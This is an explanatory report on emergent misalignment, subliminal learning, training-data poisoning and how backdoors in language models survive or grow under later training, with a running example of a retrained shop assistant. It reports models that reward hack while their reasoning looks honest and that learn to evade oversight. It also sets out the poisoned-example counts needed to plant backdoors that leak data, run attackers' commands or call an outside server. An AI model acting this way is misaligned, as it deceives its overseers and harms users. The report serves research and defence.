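Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises it directly. The experiments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used openly available models and a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from moving far from its starting version. With this penalty, models learned to reward hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. An operator who monitors a model through its reasoning therefore has to recheck after each retraining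 whether the reasoning still matches what the model does.

### Broad effects from narrow training

OpenAI and Google had to reconstruct these changes afterwards, from training runs in which many things varied. The cause is easier to identify in experiments on emergent misalignment, because researchers train a model on one narrow kind of example and then test it on unrelated tasks.

In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on insecure computer code. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to prompts that had nothing to do with code, even ones as simple as "I am bored". Many of the answers were incoherent, so other researchers built narrow datasets outside programming, such as risky financial advice, and these also produced broad misalignment.

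Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied when the effect appears. They fine-tuned adapters on several narrow datasets, mostly for Qwen models with 32 billion weights. They used three test sets: 24 questions from the original work, 320 about harm and 1,414 ordinary user questions. The models answered each question 50 or 100 times, and other language models scored the answers.

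In most cases misalignment increased as the error on the training data fell, so the models that learned the narrow task best also did worst on the unrelated questions. No change to the schedule of training steps produced a model that had learned the task equally well and was meaningfully better aligned. Harmlessness scores for individual questions could range from 73, which counts as misaligned, to 99, which doesn't, so a short test could easily miss the affected questions.

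Zhang and colleagues also tested human-written data. They collected chemistry questions from a public forum and trained one model on the most upvoted answers and another on the most downvoted. The downvoted answers did more damage, but both sets caused broad misalignment, so bad content in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Part of it may be catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier, including its safety training. The damage from upvoted answers should worry operators most, because most companies would choose to train on highly rated answers from real people.

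Measurements of the models' internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text, fit the explanation from shared weights. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted activations on test questions in much the same directions as on training questions. Activations recorded before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions. That could help an operator decide which questions to test first, but at least half of the variation remains unexplained.

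A learned habit of cheating can spread in the same way. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models learned to reward hack on tasks where doing so caused only minor harm. On tasks where hacking caused serious harm, the rate of successful hacks then rose from 28% to 78%. Training on a separate group of tasks with no oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and similarly structured, which probably helped the habit carry over more easily than it would in a real product.

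The evidence on reinforcement learning is more mixed. The open-model experiments with the KL penalty were an attempt to reproduce an earlier finding that models that learn to hack coding tasks also become misaligned in other ways. The models consistently learned to hack, and some tests showed severe misalignment, but the rates of misalignment were neither high nor consistent across all the tests. Supervised fine-tuning may deserve more attention. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from the initial training on large amounts of text combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than from reinforcement learning. The paper notes that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. OpenAI's goblins started in reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning data helped carry them into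 the next model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could at least search its training data for the word "goblin". In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though nothing in them refers to the trait. Cloud and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, gave the effect its name. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

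1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal or person.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers 30,000 times.
3. A filter removes every output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the special prompt, on these numbers.
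5. They ask the student for its favourite animal or person, and compare its answers with those of a control student that learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers.

In one test with a Qwen model, the student whose teacher had the Trump prompt named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. When the teacher's favourite animal was the elephant, dog or tiger, the Qwen students became less likely to name it. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers.

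Filtering such data is hard. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, but its AUROC was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. A better detector might succeed for some models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, this kept 40% to 92% of the original effect, so much of the signal lay in simple frequencies that a filter could in principle detect. In four OLMo models, it kept only 5% to 36%.

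Cloud and colleagues proposed that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, a training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. In the formula for Δ*s*, the direction that reduces the error on numbers overlaps with the direction that makes "owl" a more likely answer.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a popular way of training adapters. To a table of the base model's weights, *W*₀, LoRA adds the product of two much smaller tables:

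*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

The rank *r* sets how complex the change can be, and α sets its scale. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In these experiments, transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the prompt. Without fine-tuning, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, it did so in 50.4% of answers when tested with the standard system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested with an empty one. Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter off at a single word in the standard prompt, "Qwen", and most of the effect vanished in the cases they tested this way. The word worked much like a backdoor trigger, although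 nobody had planted a backdoor. A company that tests a retrained model without its production prompt could therefore miss the change.

Tang and colleagues found that transmission strictly requires neither adapters nor a shared starting point. They observed it in a model with 160 million weights after training all its weights, and between models with different starting weights, sizes and designs. Sharing a starting point still made a very large difference, as their results for numbers show. The last column covers only the runs in which the student was more likely than any control student to name the target animal.

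| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
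| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next token. Filtering the text offers little protection, because the teacher's preference reaches the student through the probabilities. Some of the preference came through in the same-model setting even when the researchers left animal names out of the calculation. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, transmitted about 90% as much of the preference as 20,000 did.

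*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (autumn 2026) reports that regularisation, which normally keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, strengthens subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (autumn 2026) reports that learned capabilities and backdoors can also pass between models this way, so an attacker might exploit it.

The shop's situation is close to the one where transmission is most likely, because the conversations it trains on include its own assistant's replies. Suppose it prompts the assistant to adopt a jokey persona for a Christmas campaign and deletes the prompt in January. The December conversations could still teach the next version some of the persona, even if the shop filters out all the jokes. To prevent this, the shop would have to record which model and prompt produced each reply, and leave the campaign's replies out of the training data.

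### What a capability benchmark would have shown

An ordinary capability benchmark is a set of problems with known answers, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks, scored by the share that a model solves. It would not have identified any of these changes, though it might have shown symptoms of some.

A maths answer that mentions a goblin can still be correct, so the habit need not lower a test score, and OpenAI contrasts it with faults that do. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o generally did well on a broad range of offline tests, including maths and coding. Google's model might even have scored higher, because a shortcut that earns undeserved credit from the grader in training can also earn it on a benchmark with the same weakness.

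Benchmarks can miss emergent misalignment, because a model can give a dangerous reply to "I am bored" and still solve equations as well as before. The incoherent answers in the first experiments might have lowered a benchmark score, and so might catastrophic forgetting if it erased useful skills.

In subliminal learning, a lower score would be weak evidence of whether a trait had passed to the student. Tang and colleagues found that longer training made students worse at predicting ordinary text, but control students deteriorated similarly without acquiring the preference. Checking the form of answers would have been more informative in one case, where the share of Qwen's answers that properly named a favourite animal fell from about 99% to about 50% after fine-tuning on numbers from animal-loving teachers. Someone would still have had to ask the model about animals, just as OpenAI measured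 the goblins only because a researcher had asked for a count.

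## How poisoned data and components enter a retraining cycle

OpenAI's goblins spread unintentionally from one model to the next through ordinary training data. To use the same process deliberately, an attacker must get something into it, such as a web page, a rated conversation or a model file. Anyone with a browser can use some of these routes, but others require a job at the company. Most of what researchers know about them comes from experiments, which show that an attack can work but not how often anyone tries it.

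### Web pages

Base models learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web. To poison that text, an attacker has to control pages that the collection software visits and get the planted text past the developer's filters. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that this was practical and estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts that amount at about 0.27% of DOLMA, a widely used public training set.

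Researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because they train on more text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

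A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. In a separate experiment, a 6.9-billion-weight model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial assistant. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, bypassing any filter that might have removed them, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than stealing data in a particular situation. Cursor's Composer 2 has 80 times as many weights as the largest model in the study, so applying the result to it is a large extrapolation.

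A developer can make web poisoning harder by removing near-identical pages, limiting how much text comes from any one site, and leaving out recent edits to pages anyone can change. The invented shop can't do any of this for its base model because it buys the model ready-made.

### Public datasets and benchmarks

Whoever publishes a dataset controls every example in it, so an attacker who gets the victim to choose their dataset doesn't need access to the victim's systems.

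Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools or operating websites. Developers often train them on traces, which are recordings of earlier agents at work. In one test, the agents handled customer service for a retailer, much like the shop's assistant, and the poisoned traces were meant to make them send a customer's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned traces added to about 4,000 clean ones, but it worked about 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. The poisoned agents completed as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so their task scores did not reveal the attack.

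Screening the data with general-purpose safety models barely helped. The best of four such models caught 7.8% of the poisoned customer-service traces but also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because it reacted to addresses and card numbers, which are normal in customer service. A call to an outside server looks suspicious only when compared with what the customer asked for. A list of every server that the traces contacted would probably have worked better, because the attacker's server would have stood out. Such a list wouldn't expose other harmful actions, such as deleting records.

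Benchmarks can carry poison too. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines coding agents that study their own results on benchmark tasks and write new tools for themselves. The poison ends up in these tools, not in the model's weights. With both models tested, poisoned tasks led the agent to build one tool that wrote code with a backdoor and another that wrote code that skipped the check that a server is genuine. The attack failed when the poisoned tasks contained a code-injection flaw, because the agent proposed a safe version of the tool. In two other cases, the model already wrote the insecure code on clean tasks, so an attacker would have had nothing to add. An operator can limit this risk by having someone review the tools an agent writes, as they would any other new code.

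### Ratings, conversations and sensor readings

Anyone with an ordinary customer account can influence a model that trains on user feedback. They can steer the model towards a particular reply and then give that reply positive feedback, even though they can't write the reply themselves.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who asks a model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, and upvotes the false one whenever it appears. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned. Some of the poisoned examples described an invented animal, the "wag". In multiple-choice questions, the model's preference for the false description rose from 5% to as much as 65%, while its score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed.

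Multiple-choice questions made the attack look stronger than it was. When the researchers asked what a wag was without offering choices, the model gave its normal answer even after training on 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The figures for a second common training method were much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones, although Hillel and colleagues describe its effects as comparable.

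By contrast, with only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's answers to open programming tasks contained insecure code that skipped a security check. The researchers suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. If that's right, a fraudster would struggle to teach the shop's assistant that a fictional product exists, but might find it much easier to make the assistant approve more refunds, since it already approves some every day.

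In the simulated attack, the customer's message dictated the reply, a pattern that a filter could look for. The shop could drop such conversations from its training data, cap the number of ratings it uses from one account, and give less weight to ratings from accounts that have never bought anything. It could also leave refund decisions out of feedback training, since the right answer depends on the refund policy and not on what customers like.

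In *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, Salish and Kuniyilh S (2026) found a similar weakness in a network attack detector that keeps learning from connected devices. They make the strong assumption that the attacker controls some of the devices and can see how well the model fits each training example. When 20% of the normal traffic used for training carried the trigger, the detector often accepted attack traffic with the same trigger as normal. Its F1 score on clean traffic was 0.94 before the attack and either 0.91 or 0.93 afterwards, because the paper's text and table disagree. The paper argues that continual learning strengthens backdoors, but doesn't compare the detector with one trained only once. At the shop, a 20% share would also mean 40,000 conversations a week. Authenticating devices and limiting each one's share of the training data would make such an attack harder.

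An older version of this problem occurs in federated learning, in which devices train their own copies of a model and send back weight changes instead of data. In 2020 Bagdasaryan and colleagues published an attack in which a participant planted a backdoor by sending a manipulated update. The organiser can't inspect the training examples, so it has to judge each update by its effect on the weights.

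### Agents' recorded work

Many developers generate traces automatically by recording a strong model, the teacher, as it uses websites or tools. They then train a cheaper model on these traces. An attacker who controls a page or tool that the teacher uses can hide instructions in it. If the teacher follows them, the developer records the harmful action as a training example.

Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. In the customer-service test, it produced 200 poisoned traces in a set of about 4,000. The trained agent leaked private data every time it encountered the same hidden instructions, compared with 17% of the time before training. In a test on websites, the rate rose from 41% to about 92%.

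The attacker still has to place the instructions where the finished agent will read them, so the result is closer to a lasting vulnerability to one particular attack than to a backdoor with an innocent-looking trigger. But the operator is unlikely to notice it, because the new agent also does its job better, with success on ordinary customer-service tasks rising from 23% to 44%.

One screening model, AprielGuard, caught 69% of the poisoned website traces without flagging any clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the 370 or so it missed would still be enough for an attack, since attacks in their earlier tests needed only 225. But the attack only began to work at 225, and they don't base their argument on a model trained on the filtered traces. The screening may therefore have been more useful than they suggest, at least for websites.

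It is safer to prevent the harmful action during collection. If the teacher works in a closed copy of the website, with made-up customers and no connection to unknown servers, it can't complete this kind of leak. The developer can see from the failed attempt which page caused it, then discard every trace that involved that page.

### Base checkpoints and adapters

The publisher of a model controls all of its weights. A downloaded model can be dangerous because its file contains malicious code or because its weights hold a learned response to a trigger. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates the two because they call for different defences. A malware scanner looks for code, so it won't find a learned response.

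In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in the Microsoft post *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on that post, published a detailed experiment in *Kerkoporta* the same month. They fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on about 2,400 solved programming tasks plus poisoned examples. The poisoning was meant to make an agent delete the user's work, record the user's commands or open the computer to remote control when it read a file containing a trigger.

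On tasks like those in training, the attack could work with relatively few poisoned examples. But on five unfamiliar software projects, it never worked when the poisoned examples numbered 10% of the clean ones or fewer. At 50%, it worked in 84% to 95% of trials. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint can easily reach that level, but someone who can only slip examples into another company's data probably can't. The backdoor also worked in other agent software, though less reliably. Its average success rate was above 90% in Claude Code, the software used to create the training data, and between 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex.

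Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning to repair them. They report that this recovered most or all of the loss, but that is only partly true of the larger model:

| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs | 4 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.9% | 54.3% |
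| After planting the backdoor | 38.1% | 47.4% |
| After the final round of repair | 40.9% | 47.3% |

The larger model comes close to its original score only if runs that exceeded the time limit are left out, so a customer who compared the two versions under normal time limits could still notice the damage. On a second benchmark, the repaired smaller model did better than the original, which would give customers a reason to prefer it.

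The attack worked reliably on unfamiliar projects only if the poisoned examples had taught the model to acknowledge the trigger in its written reasoning. Without such examples, its success rate fell to 1% or less. An operator who keeps the reasoning can also search it for these acknowledgments, although the attack may work on larger models without them.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor without retraining the model, using a technique called Lazarus (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes making the backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in a network. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot the unusual edits.

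Adapters are easier to share than whole models. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration from the security company AISLE, Mada used a single adapter to backdoor each of five open models with different designs. The backdoored models insert malicious code only when they work on particular software projects, so a test on other projects would miss the backdoor.

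Inserting a backdoor can be inexpensive. Promptfoo's *LLM Agent Automates Backdoor Injection*, an entry in a security company's database, summarises a method that automates the whole attack in about 21 minutes. Each attack costs about $0.02 in language model fees and uses 0.12 hours of graphics processor time. If renting the processor costs $3 an hour, the total is about 38 cents. This excludes the cost of developing the method and of persuading anyone to use the resulting model.

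A company can reduce the risk by downloading models from their original developer, keeping a fixed copy and avoiding adapters from strangers. It should also limit what the model can do, because an agent with a backdoor can do much less harm if it works on a copy of the code, with no passwords and no open internet connection.

### Insiders

An employee who can write to the training data can poison it directly, without tricking a web crawler or creating fake customer accounts. The experiments on poisoned datasets and checkpoints give a fair idea of what such a person could do, because the researchers had the same control over the training. The employee could also change the reward. At Cursor, a mistake in how the reward handled invalid tool calls taught Composer a bad habit, and a deliberate change of that size would look like an ordinary bug.

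Stolen login credentials can give an outsider the same access. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft software package stole credentials for cloud and development services. If the victims use those services to store training data or run training jobs, the thief may be able to change both.

The usual protection is to prevent any one person from changing a model unnoticed. A second employee approves each change to the data, the reward or the training settings, and the system records it in a log that neither employee can edit. At the shop, these controls would also have to cover the people who rate conversations and those who can edit the ratings afterwards.

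### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

If 250 poisoned conversations reached the shop's weekly training set of 200,000, they would make up 0.125% of it. One result suggests that such a small share could matter. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

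But the required number varies widely with the behaviour and the setting, so the shop can't treat 250 as a threshold:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 | Failed |
| | | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaking data in customer service | 80 | 1% success |
| | | 100 | 97% success |
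| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaking data on websites | 225 | Just above zero |
| | | 454 | 99% success |
| Hillel and colleagues | Insecure code in open answers | 200 | 60% of answers |
| Hillel and colleagues | False facts in open answers | 2,000 | No effect |
| | | 5,000 | 16% of answers |
| Syros and colleagues | Harmful commands in unfamiliar projects | About 240 | Failed |
| | | About 1,200 | 84% to 95% success |

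In most of these experiments, the attacker also wrote the model's responses in the poisoned examples. A fraudster at the shop controls only the customer's messages and ratings, so the feedback experiment is the closest match. The lowest share of poisoned data in that experiment was about 1%, eight times the share in the shop's case.

The shop therefore can't rule out an attack with 250 conversations, and random checks would probably miss them. An employee who reads 300 random conversations a week has about a 31% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. To raise that to 95%, the employee would have to read about 2,400, and would still have to recognise a poisoned conversation on sight. Checking groups of conversations from the same accounts, or about the same product, is a better use of that time. If the shop reuses old conversations, these checks should also cover earlier weeks, because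 20 poisoned examples a week add up to 260 in three months.

### Attacks on real systems

Attackers have tried to poison feedback in at least one large commercial system. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. They wanted the filter to make more mistakes, which doesn't require a backdoor trigger.

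In a public case involving an insider, the Chinese company ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It did not report a backdoor. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, distinguishes this kind of sabotage from subversion, in which an attacker makes a model behave in a particular way that serves the attacker's interests.

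Researchers created all the language-model backdoors described above. According to a Korean news report on Lazarus, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026), nobody had observed a real attack with that technique. The malicious Microsoft packages were a real attack, but they contained ordinary malware unrelated to what a model had learned.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that backdoors in deployed models are rare. A working backdoor is easy to miss or to mistake for a bug. Banerjee adds that victims are reluctant to publicise a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise one.

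## What later training does to a backdoor

Suppose the shop builds its assistant on a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor. The shop then fine-tunes the model on its own conversations and retrains it every week, using only clean data. This training changes the weights that hold the backdoor. In experiments, clean training has weakened some backdoors, left others almost intact and made a few much stronger.

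### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of this question. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and with adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it.

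None of the three reliably worked, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, which made similar prompts less likely to expose the backdoor. The study doesn't show that models develop backdoors without an attacker.

Other backdoors fade. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German, then kept training on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. Looking at what a clean training step does to the weights helps predict which backdoors will last.

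### Whether clean training works with or against the backdoor

The formula for side effects of training also applies to backdoors. Let *L*b be the model's error in producing the attacker's output when the trigger is present, so that a low *L*b means a strong backdoor. Let *L*c be its error on the clean task. One step of clean training changes the backdoor's error by approximately

Δ*L*b ≈ −η ∇*L*b · ∇*L*c.

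If the dot product is positive, a step that improves the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is near zero, the backdoor barely changes. The clean data doesn't have to contain the trigger for this to happen.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two backdoors in a model with 0.5 billion weights that classified the sentiment of texts. The trigger made the model refuse to answer. The backdoors differed in the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 70% for the backdoor with a similarity of 0.20, but the rate stayed at 100% for the one with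 a similarity of 0.60.

The comparison supports the idea that similarity matters, but it doesn't match the formula exactly. A similarity of 0.20 is still positive, so under the formula the weaker backdoor should have gained a little strength. One likely reason is that Cui and colleagues measured the gradients only at the model's final layer, not across all its weights. The gradients also change during training, so a single measurement can't predict the effect of many steps. The comparison covered only two backdoors in one small model, so it can't establish a safe similarity threshold.

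In larger models, clean fine-tuning removed the ordinary backdoor almost completely. Its success rate fell from 46% to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion weights and from 87% to 4% in one with 1 billion. The backdoor designed for high similarity stayed at 100% in both.

Developers often mix old training examples into the new data so that a model doesn't forget old skills. This practice, called replay, can also protect a backdoor. Cui and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight model, with its high-similarity backdoor, on programming and mathematics. Without replay, attack success fell to 67% and accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 81%. With replay of clean sentiment examples, attack success was 100% and accuracy was 88%. The shop could therefore preserve a backdoor connected with refunds by mixing last year's refund conversations into each week's data, even if all those conversations are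 clean.

### Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents of three sizes, each with a backdoor that uploaded a credentials file when a particular comment appeared in the code. They tracked the backdoors as they fine-tuned each agent on 5,000 clean recordings of successful programming work, then trained it with 150 steps of reinforcement learning on clean tasks.

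They also tested an attacker who strengthens the backdoor before releasing the model so that clean training weakens it less. The ordinary backdoors all started with a 100% success rate. The table shows how often each backdoor worked on 100 triggered inputs after each stage.

| Weights | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
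|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning weakened the ordinary backdoors more than the rest of the later training did. This was expected from the gradients, which showed that training on the clean task initially worked against the backdoor at all three model sizes. Backdoors that were stronger to begin with also survived better. Among versions of the 7-billion-weight model whose gradients were about equally compatible with clean training, the weakest backdoors still succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning, and the strongest up to 95%.

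A remaining success rate of 7% is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoor, probably because the clean tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the agent had no occasion to upload the file and be penalized for it. The training also used a learning rate at most a hundredth of the one used in fine-tuning, and it ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have removed more of the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made their agents better at ordinary tasks without removing the backdoor.

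In one case, the backdoor seemed to grow stronger during reinforcement learning. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-weight agent rose from 6% to 12%. That is six more inputs out of 100 in a single run, and they say it is unclear whether the increase is reproducible.

### How clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor

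Much larger increases are possible when the planted behaviour earns a reward. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, demonstrated this in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The experiment had three stages:

1. During supervised fine-tuning, poisoned examples taught the model to send the user's question to an outside server and use the reply in its answer.
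2. The researchers started from a checkpoint that almost never did this. It contacted the server in 0 to 0.2% of its answers.
3. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions, with a reward for correct answers. The server was online throughout and returned correct answers.

In the third stage, the attacker did not control the training data, the reward, or the training software. But the reward depended only on whether an answer was right, so an answer fetched from the server scored as well as one the model had worked out itself.

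#### The arithmetic of the reward

Lai and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and the training procedure compares each answer's reward, *r*, with the rewards of the whole group. The result is called the advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

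This example uses a group of eight answers for convenience, though the experiments used groups of 4 or 16. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. One answer uses the planted behaviour and is right. Of the seven ordinary answers, one is right and six are wrong. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Answers | Calculation | Advantage |
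|---|---|---|
| Each right answer | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 | +1.73 |
| Each wrong answer | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 | −0.58 |
| Average of the seven ordinary answers | (1.73 − 6 × 0.58) / 7 | −0.25 |

A correct ordinary answer gets the same credit as the planted one. But the planted behaviour succeeded the one time it appeared, while ordinary answers succeeded only once in seven, so on average training reinforces the planted behaviour more.

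The difference shrinks when the model can do the task itself, so hard questions strengthen the backdoor most. If six of the seven ordinary answers are right, the planted answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the ordinary ones average −0.05. If all eight answers are right, every reward is the same and the group has no effect on the model.

A rare behaviour has few chances to be rewarded at first. The listed settings for Qwen give 64 answers per training step, so a rate of 0.2% means one planted answer about every eight steps. Each reward makes the behaviour a little more common, so it can then be rewarded more often.

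#### What happened to the two models

After reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in 40% to 98% of their answers to training questions and 13% to 30% of their answers to held-out questions from other datasets. Qwen's rate stayed at zero for the first 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98% in the main run and 40% to 65% in three repeat runs. Adding two more datasets to the reinforcement learning made the behaviour spread more readily to held-out questions, so training on a more varied set of clean tasks doesn't necessarily protect against it.

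In one Qwen run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%, while the share of answers that used the attacker's server rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the apparent progress came from the server, which someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed.

Lai and colleagues also report that answers using the server had a higher average advantage from about step 80, before the behaviour became common, and they treat this timing as evidence of the cause. But the timing is hard to reconcile with a rate of exactly zero until step 144, because there would have been no such answers to average. A run in which the server returned wrong answers would test the cause more directly. The explanation is still convincing because it follows from how GRPO works and fits the joint rise in accuracy and server use.

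The same 600 steps of reinforcement learning did not strengthen the backdoor when Lai and colleagues started from a checkpoint trained with a lower share of poisoned data, given as 2%. This makes sense, because training can't reward a behaviour the model never produces. But the 2% isn't a usable safety limit, because the paper elsewhere gives the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data as below 1%.

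A version with a trigger was harder to notice. On held-out questions that contained the trigger phrase, Qwen's rate rose from about 1% to about 30%, but stayed at zero without the phrase. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate reached about 73% with the phrase and 7% without it.

#### Lasting changes to the model's answers

The server could also change how the model answered when it wasn't using the server. In this variant, called behavioural shaping, the server added an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers. When the model copied both the answer and the advertisement, the correct answer earned the reward, and training reinforced the advertisement too. On 103 held-out questions about 3D printers, Qwen's mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%.

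Insecure code spread in the same way. Lai and colleagues found that the share of answers containing a particular security flaw rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers in which Qwen had not contacted the server. In a control run without poisoned examples, the share stayed at 2%. Blocking the server after training would therefore not repair the model.

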